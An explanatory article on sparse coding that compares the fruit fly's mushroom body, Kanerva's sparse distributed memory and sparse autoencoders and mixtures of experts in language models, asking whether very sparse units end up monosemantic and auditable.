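# Sparse Coding in Brains and Single-Concept Units in Very Sparse Artificial Networks

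## What do "sparse" and "monosemantic" mean?

Sparse coding represents information by strongly activating only a few units out of a large set for each input. A unit is any element whose activity we can measure separately, such as a neuron in a brain or an artificial neuron in a network. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) gives the example of a brain that uses 10 neurons out of 10,000 to encode an image of a lion. The activity fraction, written *a*, is the share of units active for a typical input. In the lion example, it is 0.1%.

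Neuroscientists have studied sparse codes for decades, including in the Kenyon cells of the insect brain and in human "concept cells", which respond to one person or place across different pictures. AI researchers now build sparse layers too, partly to save computation and partly in the hope that a rarely active unit will stand for one thing. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. If a language model had a monosemantic unit for harmful requests, an auditor could treat its activity as a clear sign of such a request. The question is whether extreme sparsity, combined with a very large number of candidate units, produces monosemantic units or only units that look specialized on the inputs tested.

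Ordinary artificial neurons are often polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in a vision network responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info, an introductory site, explains that one can test whether this neuron detects a shared property, such as sleekness, by generating many images that strongly activate it and checking whether snakes and ferrets appear. Researchers who ran experiments of this kind found only cats and cars.

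### Local, sparse and dense codes

The table below shows three ways the same six units could represent six concepts. Each string gives the states of the six units in order, with 1 for active and 0 for silent.

| Concept | Local code | Sparse distributed code | Dense code |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | `100000` | `110000` | `110100` |
| piano | `010000` | `011000` | `011010` |
| bridge | `001000` | `001100` | `001101` |
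| lemon | `000100` | `000110` | `100110` |
| storm | `000010` | `000011` | `010011` |
| clock | `000001` | `100001` | `101001` |
| *Activity fraction* | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| *Concepts per unit* | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In a local code, each unit represents at most one concept. Neuroscientists nickname such a unit a "grandmother cell". *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the name to a joke in a 1969 lecture by Jerome Lettvin. A local code can still use many units for the same concept. For example, a thousand neurons could all represent one grandmother, as long as none of them responds to anything else.

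A local code can represent only one concept per unit, so six units give six concepts. Activating two units out of six gives 15 possible patterns, and activating three gives 20. With 1,000 units, a local code gives 1,000 concepts, while activating 10 units at a time gives about 2.6 × 10²³ patterns. *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex* (Földiák, 2002) argues that sparse codes are a good compromise for a brain. Dense codes offer far more patterns than an animal will ever use, and new learning in them tends to disturb old learning. Local codes avoid this problem, but nothing learned about one item carries over to another. Patterns in a sparse code overlap slightly, which lets some learning carry over between items.

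A sparse code that suits a brain may still not suit an auditor who inspects units one at a time. A readout, a later stage that pools many units to reach a decision, can identify "dog" in the sparse code because units 1 and 2 are active together. Neither unit is enough on its own, because unit 1 also responds to "clock" and unit 2 to "piano". Földiák points out that a sparse code could even assign its patterns to items at random and be exactly as sparse as a code whose units stand for meaningful properties. A low activity fraction alone therefore doesn't show whether any unit stands for something meaningful.

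### Counting concepts per unit

"Sparse" can describe two different things in a table like this. Population sparseness is how few of the units a single input activates (the 1s in one string). Lifetime sparseness is how few of the inputs activate a single unit (the 1s at one position, down the column).

Counting the ones both ways links the two. Take *C* concepts and *N* units. Each concept activates *aN* units on average, so the whole table holds *C* × *aN* ones. Sharing those ones among the *N* units gives each unit *C* × *a* of them, and *N* cancels:

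**concepts per unit = number of concepts × activity fraction**

In the sparse code above, the average unit responds to 6 × 2/6 = 2 concepts. With 1,000 concepts and 1% activity, it responds to 10, whether there are 500 units or 5 million. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) states the underlying fact that average sparseness and average selectivity are equal for on/off units. Both are the number of active entries in the table divided by the total number of entries.

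Even with only 1% of units active, each unit responds to ten concepts on average, which is far from monosemantic. To reach an average of one, the activity fraction has to fall to 1/*C*, here 0.1%. Adding units helps only if the number of active units grows more slowly than the total. If ten units are active, increasing the total from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the average from ten concepts per unit to one.

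The identity fixes only the average number of concepts per unit. If one of 100 units fires for all 1,000 concepts and the other 99 stay silent, the average is still 10 concepts per unit and population sparseness is still 1%, but the active unit has no selectivity. Activity can be uneven in real brains too. In the rat recordings of *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, half the cells did not respond to any of the simple sounds played. Only a small fraction of cells responded vigorously to any given tone, even though tuning was broad. Rolls and Treves (1990) treat sparse coding and fine tuning as equivalent only when the stimuli spread their activity evenly over the network.

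Units with graded activity need a different measure. A common one is $S = 1 - E[r]^2/E[r^2]$, where *r* is the response and *E* is an average over inputs for lifetime sparseness or over units for population sparseness. For an on/off unit, *S* reduces to 1 − *a*. For graded responses, average lifetime sparseness and average population sparseness no longer have to be equal, and *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that the two measures are poorly correlated in some coding schemes.

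The number of concepts per unit also depends on what counts as one concept. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses a code for coloured shapes in which a green square activates one unit for "green" and another for "square". With four colours and four shapes, the "green" unit responds to four of the sixteen coloured shapes. That is four concepts per unit if each coloured shape counts as a concept, but only one if colours and shapes are counted separately. Olah calls this arrangement composition. It allows a sentence or picture containing many concepts to activate many units, each of them monosemantic. The *a* in the identity must then be the activity that one concept causes, which is smaller than the activity that the whole input causes.

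### Superposition

Superposition causes more trouble for an auditor than composition does. It means representing more concepts than there are dimensions, by giving the concepts overlapping directions. (Papers on neural networks usually call the concepts "features".)

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its state is a point in a plane, and the network has to represent three concepts. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but the network can give each concept an arrow of length 1 and space the arrows 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a concept by taking the dot product of the state with that concept's arrow. When only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, a standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. When two concepts are present, each reads 0.5 instead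 of 1. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

The scheme therefore works if the concepts rarely coincide. If each is present independently on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, compared with half of all inputs if each is present half the time. However, the scheme makes single neurons harder to interpret. If the first arrow lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activity is 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the others, so it reacts to all three.

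Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks learn such arrangements in training. They trained small networks to compress five concepts of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it represented all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Here the concepts in the data are sparse, and their sparsity makes neurons *more* polysemantic, because packing sparse concepts together causes so little error.

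Making the neurons themselves sparse does not necessarily make them monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token (a word or piece of a word). If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must otherwise split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, because its loss is lower. Bricken and colleagues expect this in language models generally,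 because those models are trained on this kind of loss, called cross-entropy. Networks trained on squared error do not necessarily have the problem, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues are interested in sparse autoencoders.

### Sparse autoencoders, mixtures of experts and sparse weights

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the internal activity of a finished model to pull superposed concepts apart. Its units are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than the model's layer has dimensions. An encoder multiplies the activity vector *x* by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which gives an activity $f_i$ for each latent. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is latent *i*'s direction. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, training minimizes the squared error of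 the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the latents' total activity, which drives most latents to zero. They applied SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents to a layer of 512 neurons. The average number of latents active on one input is called L0. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) studies an SAE with about a million latents and an L0 of 107, an activity fraction of roughly 0.01%. The training objective rewards only accurate rebuilding with few latents, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the latents match concepts.

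A mixture of experts (MoE) has sparsity built into the model itself. Each MoE layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router. For every token, the router scores all the experts and selects the *k* with the highest scores. Only those *k* experts run on that token, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of their outputs. Designers often add a balancing term to the training objective, because otherwise the router may never select some experts. The ratio of active experts to all experts is the routing sparsity, and a lower ratio means sparser routing. An expert is a much coarser unit than a latent, since it contains many neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) describes a model as "more monosemantic" when it has less superposition. The paper notes that a neuron can stay polysemantic even when no concepts overlap,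 if the concepts' directions do not line up with the neurons.

Weights can also be sparse, meaning that most connections between units are zero and each unit depends on only a few others. This makes it easier to trace where a unit's activity comes from, but it doesn't limit how often the unit fires. A neuron with three incoming connections may still be active on half of all inputs. Rare firing doesn't require sparse weights either, since an SAE latent with thousands of incoming weights may fire on one token in ten thousand.

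### What an auditable unit requires

A unit is auditable if a reviewer can check its label for accuracy, coverage and effect on behavior. A unit shows apparent specialization if it looks selective on the inputs tested but fails on a wider range of inputs, against a random baseline or under intervention. Bricken and colleagues, for example, ran most of the necessary checks on a latent they labelled "Arabic script".

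*Selectivity over the full range of inputs.* Labels usually come from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, where it looks most selective. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, but that share is 98% when the latent is highly active and only 25% when it is barely active.

Examples that activate a unit cannot show which instances of its concept it misses. The Arabic latent does not activate on some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent does. To measure such gaps, Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the texts that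 had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% for real examples. So the failures come mostly from gaps in the latents rather than flaws in the test. The true rate may be higher than 6%, since the method excluded rare latents and those that stopped activating when their examples were shortened. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents sampled could be scored.

When a unit rarely fires, a bad label for it can look accurate. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test sample will probably contain neither, in which case always predicting "silent" is right on every token, regardless of the label. A label therefore deserves credit only if it predicts activity better than an uninformative guess does, and a trained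 unit, similarly, only if it does better than a random one.

A latent's causal effect on the model's output should match its concept. An SAE learns from a model's activity, so a latent could reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to SAEs in general, arguing that accurately rebuilding a model's activity does not imply a causal role. Researchers can test for a causal role by changing the latent's value. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they held it at its maximum after a prompt that counted from one to ten, the model continued in Arabic script. They chose this latent partly because it is easy to check, since the Unicode standard lists exactly which characters belong to the script. They say most of their latents would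 be much harder to test this way, and give text about fantasy games as an example.

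## What does the fruit fly gain from many cells that rarely fire?

The mushroom body, a paired structure in the insect brain, stores a fruit fly's memories of smells. It spreads signals from about 50 types of input neuron over about 2,000 Kenyon cells, a step neuroscientists call expansion. Only 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells respond reliably to a given odor. Researchers have mapped nearly all of the wiring in this circuit. They can also switch off the neuron that keeps Kenyon cell activity sparse, then test whether the fly still tells odors apart.

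### From odor to action

An odor first activates receptor neurons on the fly's antennae and mouthparts. Most of these neurons carry a single type of receptor, and neurons with the same type send their signals to the same glomerulus, a small cluster of synapses. Projection neurons carry the signals onward. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* maps the circuit's neurons and synapses from electron microscope images. It counts 51 glomeruli and 126 projection neurons that enter the main input region of the mushroom body. Most projection neurons get their input from one glomerulus, so there are only about 50 separate channels.

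The code in these channels is dense. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) reviews experiments in which the average odor activated 59% of projection neurons but only 6% of Kenyon cells. Part of the drop comes from the Kenyon cells themselves, which each receive about six inputs on average and usually fire only when several are active at once. *Olfactory Representations by Drosophila Mushroom Body Neurons*, based on electrical recordings from individual cells, also reports that the effect of each input fades quickly, leaving little time for successive inputs to add up.

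The rest of the drop comes from inhibition. On each side of the brain, one large neuron called APL (anterior paired lateral) receives signals from the Kenyon cells and inhibits them more strongly the more they fire. A fixed firing threshold limits activity poorly, because a threshold that suits a weak odor lets a strong one activate far too many cells. *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity* reports that the inhibition scales with the input, which makes the average strength of the signals reaching Kenyon cells more similar across odors. *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* found that the inhibition is stronger near the active part of APL than far away, although models often treat it as equal everywhere.

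The 2,000 Kenyon cells then converge on very few output neurons. *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* reports 34 of them, of 21 types, in each half of the brain. Some promote approach and others avoidance. Learning changes the synapses between the Kenyon cells and these output neurons. When an electric shock accompanies an odor, certain neurons release dopamine along a stretch of the Kenyon cells' axons. The dopamine reaches both active and silent cells, but it weakens only the synapses of cells that are active then. Those synapses lead to neurons that promote approach, so when the fly next smells the odor, its drive to approach is weaker and it avoids the odor. Reward instead weakens synapses onto neurons that promote avoidance.

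A memory therefore attaches to a set of Kenyon cells. If a harmless odor activates many of the same cells, its signals pass through the weakened synapses and the fly avoids it too. Sparse activity makes this mistake rarer because unrelated odors share fewer cells. Two odors that each activate a random half of the 2,000 cells share about 500 of the 1,000 cells each activates, while two that each activate a random 5% share about 5 of 100.

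### How random is the wiring?

Caron, Ruta and colleagues (2013), in *Random convergence of olfactory inputs in the Drosophila mushroom body*, traced the inputs of 200 individual Kenyon cells back to their glomeruli. Each cell received input from a different combination of glomeruli. The researchers found no pattern in the combinations when they compared the glomeruli by odor tuning, anatomy or developmental origin. Knowing one of a cell's inputs did not appear to help predict the others.

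Later connectomes covered the whole population and revealed some structure. In *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) questioned whether the connections are purely random. According to Benton's summary in *Drosophila olfaction* (2022), projection neurons that carry food odors converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance. Some channels also feed more Kenyon cells than others. Parnas and colleagues expect these biases to make some important odors easier to learn about and to help flies generalize between odors from similar natural sources.

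The roughly 8% of Kenyon cells that receive mainly visual input show a similar mixture of chance and bias. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* (Ganguly, Heckman and colleagues, 2024) compared these cells on the two sides of one fly's brain. The combinations of inputs differed between the sides and were consistent with random sampling, but some inputs appeared far more often than others on both sides.

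Researchers disagree about how much the structure matters. Krishnamurthy, Hermundstad and colleagues (2022), in *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors*, modelled the circuit and found that any order they added to the expansion made it worse at recalling learned associations in noise. *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships* measured odor responses in real flies and found that the similarities between odors in the mushroom body differed significantly from those a random network would produce. These similarities matched how odors occur together in natural sources better than they matched chemical similarity. Both results could be right, because wiring biased toward food odors may be worse for arbitrary associations but better for the ones a fly usually needs.

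### Why expansion separates overlapping patterns

Suppose a fly had only two input channels. Odor A activates the first, odor B activates the second, and a blend activates both. On a graph with one axis per channel, A is at (1, 0), B is at (0, 1), the blend is at (1, 1) and clean air is at (0, 0). The fly needs an output neuron that fires for A and for B but not for the blend or clean air.

An output neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires above some threshold cannot do this. The threshold can't be negative, or clean air would set the neuron off. Each weight must exceed the threshold, since A and B must each trigger the neuron alone. Their sum then exceeds it too, so the neuron also fires for the blend. Geometrically, no straight line separates A and B from the blend and clean air.

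Adding a Kenyon cell that fires only when both channels are active moves the blend to (1, 1, 1), while the other three points have a third coordinate of zero. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 give totals of 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for the blend, so a threshold of 0.5 now works for the output neuron. The Kenyon cell needs its own threshold because a cell that only added its two inputs would put A at (1, 0, 1), B at (0, 1, 1) and the blend at (1, 1, 2), and the output neuron can already compute that sum from the two channels.

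Real odors overlap across dozens of channels. Kenyon cells sample these channels at random, which has a similar effect to wiring a cell for each blend. In a simple example with 50 channels, each odor activates 25, and each Kenyon cell samples six different channels at random. A cell fires if enough of its six channels are active. The table gives the expected share of one odor's active Kenyon cells that a second odor also activates.

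| Input channels the two odors share | Cell needs 6 of 6 (1.1% of cells active) | Cell needs 5 of 6 (9.5% active) | Cell needs 4 of 6 (33% active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 25 (52%) | 1% | 10% | 35% |
| 20 of 25 (80%) | 22% | 42% | 63% |
| 24 of 25 (96%) | 76% | 83% | 89% |

The middle column is close to the fly's activity fraction. With 2,000 cells, each odor activates about 189, and two odors that share 80% of their channels have only about 79 active cells in common. The overlap shrinks because a cell needs several active channels at once, so replacing even a few of the odor's channels silences many cells and activates others. More similar odors still overlap more, and nearly identical inputs activate nearly the same cells, which is useful because the same odor never produces exactly the same activity twice. Adding Kenyon cells doesn't change the expected percentages, but it brings the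 actual overlap closer to them and gives the output neurons more cells to learn from.

Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, asked how many inputs each cell should have. They measured the dimension of a layer's activity, roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies:

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

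Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activity along one of its principal directions. If all the activity lies on one line, *D* is 1. If it varies equally in *M* directions, *D* is *M*. For *M* cells with equal variance, the formula becomes

$$D = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\,r^2}$$

where $r^2$ is the average squared correlation between two cells. With 2,000 cells and an $r^2$ of just 0.01, the dimension is about 95. Doubling the number of cells raises it only to about 98. Adding cells therefore helps little once correlations set the limit.

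Those correlations are stronger when each cell has very few inputs or very many. If each cell had one input, 50 channels would allow only 50 different cells, and a layer of 2,000 would contain about 40 copies of each. Seven inputs allow almost 100 million combinations, so duplicates are very rare. But cells with many inputs have more of them in common. Two cells that each sample 25 of the 50 channels share half their inputs on average, while two that each sample seven share about one. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues calculated that the dimension peaks when the number of inputs matches the anatomy, at about seven for Kenyon cells and about four for granule cells, which play a comparable role in the cerebellum. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* found that a small number of inputs was best for every task studied, although the best activity fraction varied by task.

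The wiring that best supports learning makes Kenyon cells hard to label, because it gives each cell an arbitrary mixture of several channels. A cell with a single input would be easy to describe, since it would repeat the signal from one type of receptor.

### Blocking the inhibition

If sparse activity helps a fly tell odors apart, a fly with denser activity should confuse similar odors. Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) tested this by blocking APL in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*. They bred flies that had a heat-sensitive protein in both APL neurons, one or neither, at random. At 32 °C the protein stops a neuron from signaling to other neurons, while at 21 °C the neuron works normally. Flies with the protein in neither neuron served as controls. The experimenters learned which group each fly belonged to only when they dissected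 its brain afterwards.

Brain imaging with seven odors confirmed that blocking APL made the code denser. Kenyon cells responded across more of the imaged area, and their response patterns for different odors became more correlated.

The researchers then tested 694 flies, each alone in a small chamber with a different odor flowing in from each end. They first recorded which side each fly preferred. Next they paired one odor with electric shocks for a minute, and five minutes later they gave the fly the original choice again. Each fly's score was the increase in the share of time it spent on the side of the unpunished odor.

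The punished odor was always a 4:1 mixture of two fruity-smelling chemicals, isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate. In the hard version of the task, the other odor was a 1:4 mixture of the same chemicals. In the easy version it was δ-decalactone, which activates the fly's receptors only weakly and in an unrelated pattern.

On the similar pair, flies with both APL neurons blocked learned worse than controls at 32 °C but not at 21 °C (P = 0.0012 for the interaction). On the dissimilar pair, blocking made no detectable difference (P = 0.53). A direct test showed that the effect of blocking differed significantly between the two pairs (P = 0.009). The groups were fairly small, with 16 to 55 flies each.

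The punished odor was the same in both tasks, and blocking APL made its pattern denser each time. Yet the flies could still tell it from the dissimilar odor, δ-decalactone, whose pattern stayed sparse and overlapped little with the punished odor's. Lin and colleagues conclude that sparse coding helps this kind of learning only by reducing the overlap between patterns.

They acknowledge that blocking APL might impair learning for reasons unrelated to sparsity. A decisive experiment would be to activate chosen sets of Kenyon cells with different amounts of sparsity and overlap, which was not technically possible in 2014. However, the impairment was not a general failure to learn, since flies also showed no significant deficit on a second dissimilar pair of odors. Parnas and colleagues describe supporting evidence that doesn't involve blocking APL. When researchers gave Kenyon cells extra inputs,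 the cells became more active and the flies got worse at telling similar odors apart.

Sparser coding does not always improve learning. Lin and colleagues also tried a weaker manipulation that reduced the production of APL's inhibitory transmitter. This slightly raised some Kenyon cell responses without making the population code less sparse. Earlier studies had found that reducing the transmitter this way could improve learning, possibly because somewhat stronger Kenyon cell responses make a memory easier to retrieve.

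Overlap can also be useful. In experiments that Parnas and colleagues review, flies trained to avoid odor A preferred a similar odor, A′, when they could move back and forth between the two. When choosing between A′ and an unrelated odor, they avoided A′ as well. So flies can treat A and A′ as different or alike depending on the choice.

### What one Kenyon cell responds to

A Kenyon cell fires for any odor that activates enough of its inputs. If 6% of the cells respond to each of 100 odors, the average cell responds to six odors, by the identity in the previous section. With random wiring, those six need not share a source or use. Some may well be related, since similar odors activate similar channels and food channels tend to converge, but the cell does not represent any single odor.

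Individual cells are also unreliable. Parnas and colleagues estimate that 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells respond consistently to an odor, while about 20% respond only on some presentations. Two very similar odors may activate nearly the same reliable cells, in which case the less reliable ones carry more of the difference between the odors. Labels based only on consistent responses would leave out this activity, which may help the fly tell the odors apart.

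Cells can differ greatly in how selective they are even when the average fraction of active cells stays the same. Abdelrahman, Vasilaki and Lin (2021), in *Compensatory variability in network parameters enhances memory performance*, simulated 2,000 Kenyon cells with an average of 10% active per odor. When all cells had the same threshold and the same number and strength of inputs, almost 80% were highly selective across 20 odors. When the researchers varied these properties as much as they vary in real flies, more than half of the cells responded to none of the odors, some responded to many, and the model learned less accurately. Real flies appear to compensate for some of this variation, because Kenyon cells with more inputs tend to have weaker ones in the connectome.

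Some cells in the same simulations look meaningful by chance. A random half of the odors were paired with reward and the rest with punishment. If a cell responds to only three of the 20 odors, there is a 21% chance that all three fall in the same group. The cell would then look like a "reward cell" or a "punishment cell", although its inputs have nothing to do with either. For a cell that responds to ten odors, the chance is about 1 in 90,000.

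The odors that a particular Kenyon cell responds to also differ from fly to fly. The projection neurons respond in much the same way in every fly, but each fly's Kenyon cells combine their signals differently, so a researcher who has labelled a Kenyon cell in one fly generally can't find its counterpart in another. The output neurons nevertheless respond similarly across flies. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, attribute this to the large number of Kenyon cells that each output neuron pools, and found that it does not require learning. A rough calculation illustrates the effect of pooling. If each of 2,000 cells independently has a 6% chance of responding to an odor, about 120 cells respond in each fly, with a standard deviation of about 11, or 9% of the total. The total is therefore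 fairly predictable, even though whether any particular cell responds is almost entirely a matter of chance.

Parnas and colleagues note that pairs of odors that produce similar Kenyon cell patterns in one fly tend to do so in another. In *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*, Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) found that flies can learn arbitrary input patterns as cues, even if the patterns don't come from real odors. In the model of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, output neurons can learn an association from any of several subsets of Kenyon cells, so losing a particular cell should matter little.

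A local code, with one Kenyon cell per odor, would be far easier to label, but it would have the usual limits on capacity and generalization. It would also be fragile, because the fly would miss an odor entirely if that odor's one cell failed to respond.

### A prediction for artificial networks

The fly circuit suggests that sparse expansion can make concepts easy to read out even when no single unit represents a concept. If an artificial layer works the same way, a readout from the whole layer should identify a concept much better than the best single unit. Copies of the network trained from different random starting weights should differ in their individual units but support similar readouts. Some units should also look selective in a layer with random input weights, so selectivity alone would not show that training had produced a unit for a concept.

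The inference is weakest regarding how the wiring forms. In the standard account of the mushroom body, learning changes the synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons but not the combinations of inputs that Kenyon cells receive. Sparse autoencoders, mixtures of experts and weight-sparse transformers all learn their input weights. If a unit for a particular concept lowers the training loss, training can assemble the inputs that detect it, whereas a Kenyon cell would have to get them by luck. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that even their argument for few inputs fails when the input synapses are trained with supervision, because dense wiring then becomes advantageous. The convergence of food channels hints that evolution may have shaped the fly's input combinations in a similar way. Learned weights still don't guarantee monosemantic units, since a unit that responds to several concepts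 can give a lower loss, as in the four-concept example of Bricken and colleagues.

The odors that researchers have tried also limit the evidence from the fly. Lin and colleagues imaged responses to seven odors, and a widely used set of receptor recordings covers 110, nearly all of them single chemicals. Natural smells are mixtures, so a Kenyon cell that responds to an apparently arbitrary handful of chemicals could respond consistently to one kind of rotting fruit, and tests with pure chemicals might never reveal it.

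## How many memories does one unit hold in sparse distributed memory?

We don't know how many odors a Kenyon cell responds to, because nobody can test a fly on every odor. It is simple to count how many memories a unit holds in sparse distributed memory, a mathematical model of human long-term memory from Pentti Kanerva's 1988 book. Its layout resembles the mushroom body's, with a fixed, random expansion into sparsely active units and learning only at the output. In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out that a published model of the mushroom body implements a variant of Kanerva's design, apparently without its creators knowing.

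### How the memory works

An ordinary computer memory has one location for every address, so 20-bit addresses require about a million locations. Kanerva wanted an address long enough to describe a whole concept or moment of experience, such as 1,000 bits. There are about 10³⁰¹ such addresses, far too many for each to have its own location. The design in Kanerva (1992), *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, has a million locations, each with a fixed, random 1,000-bit address. Denning (1986), *A View of Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory*, explains that the memory is called "sparse" because its locations lie sparsely among the possible addresses, and "distributed" because each stored item is spread over many locations. Activity in the model is also sparse, but the name doesn't refer to that.

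An input address almost never matches a location's address exactly, so the memory activates every location within a set Hamming distance, which is the number of bits in which two addresses differ. Two random 1,000-bit addresses differ in 500 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. In the main example from Kanerva's book, which Brogliato, Chada and Linhares (2014) describe in *Sparse distributed memory*, a location becomes active if it lies within 451 bits of the input. This limit is about three standard deviations below the average distance, so about one location in 1,000 becomes active. Even so, a location 451 bits away agrees with the input on only 55% of the bits.

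Each location has a row of counters, one for each bit of the words it stores, all starting at zero. Writing a word adds 1 to the counters in every active location where the word has a 1, and subtracts 1 where it has a 0. *Sparse Distributed Memory Prototype* (Flynn, Kanerva and colleagues, 1988) gives an example in which the words `10010011` and `10000011` go into the same location. Its eight counters are then 2, −2, −2, 0, −2, −2, 2 and 2. The fourth counter is 0 because the words differ in that bit, and the location doesn't record which word had the 1.

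To read, the memory activates the locations near a given address and adds up their counters bit by bit. It outputs a 1 where the total is positive and a 0 elsewhere. If a word serves as its own address, a damaged copy of the word can retrieve the intact one.

### Ten items per location

Kanerva's example stores 10,000 random items in a million locations, with an activity fraction of 0.001. Each item is copied into about 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 locations. A given location has a one-in-a-million chance (0.001 × 0.001) of being active for both of two unrelated items, so the two items share about one location. Each location is active for about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 items. This is the identity for concepts per unit, with items in place of concepts.

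As the memory stores more items, the number of items per location grows, but the overlap between two unrelated items stays at one location on average. Kanerva's design rules concern this overlap. In *A Cerebellar-Model Associative Memory as a Generalized Random-Access Memory*, Kanerva (1989) advises that the number of active locations should not exceed the square root of the total. For a million locations the limit is 1,000, which gives an average overlap of one location.

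Recall works even though every location is a mixture. Suppose we read at an item's exact address. The 1,000 active locations contain 1,000 copies of that item and about 10,000 copies of other items. The target's copies all push each total in the same direction, while the other items have a 1 about as often as a 0 and mostly cancel out. Kanerva gives the variance of a total as

$$\sigma^2 \approx (T-1)(\lambda + \lambda^2) + \Lambda$$

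where *T* is the number of stored items, λ is the average number of locations two items share and Λ is the number of copies of the target. With *T* = 10,000, λ = 1 and Λ = 1,000, the standard deviation is about 145. The target contributes 1,000, almost seven times as much, so the chance of getting a bit wrong is about 3 in a trillion.

A single location does much worse. If it holds ten random items, the sign of one of its counters matches a given item's bit only 62% of the time (breaking ties at random), compared with 50% for guessing. Inspecting one location would therefore reveal very little about any of the ten items, but pooling 1,000 such locations that all hold the same item recovers that item in full.

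The copies also let recall tolerate errors in the address. Brogliato and colleagues consider a cue that is wrong in 200 of its 1,000 bits. It shares about 97 active locations with the target, and they calculate that one read gets 83% of the bits right. The output is wrong in only 170 bits, and using it as the next cue brings the next output closer to the target. They calculate that this works for cues with up to 209 wrong bits.

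Their simulations reached the limits of recall sooner than Kanerva's theory predicted. With 1,000-bit addresses, recall tolerated very few wrong bits in the cue once 40,000 items were stored, while the theory put the memory's capacity just below 100,000. Brogliato and colleagues suspect that some locations fill up faster than others. Another likely cause is that their calculation treats all copies of other items as independent, although two copies of the same item always agree. Kanerva's 1992 formula accounts for this agreement through the λ² term. In this example, the term doubles the variance, which halves the predicted capacity to just under 50,000. With the larger variance, a cue with 200 wrong bits would be too far away, because a read would get only about 75% of the bits right, compared with 80% in the cue itself.

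### When does a location hold only one item?

Each of the 10,000 items has a 1-in-1,000 chance of activating a given location, independently of the others. The number of items in a location therefore follows a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events) with a mean of 10. About 92% of locations hold between 5 and 15 items.

An auditor would want locations that hold exactly one. If the mean is *m*, the share of locations with exactly one item is $me^{-m}$ and the share with none is $e^{-m}$. Among the locations in use, the share that hold a single item is therefore

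$$\frac{m e^{-m}}{1 - e^{-m}} = \frac{m}{e^m - 1}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 items with 1,000 copies each. Only the number of locations changes from row to row.

| Locations | Activity fraction | Mean items per location | Empty locations | Used locations with exactly one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 1 | 37% | 58% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |

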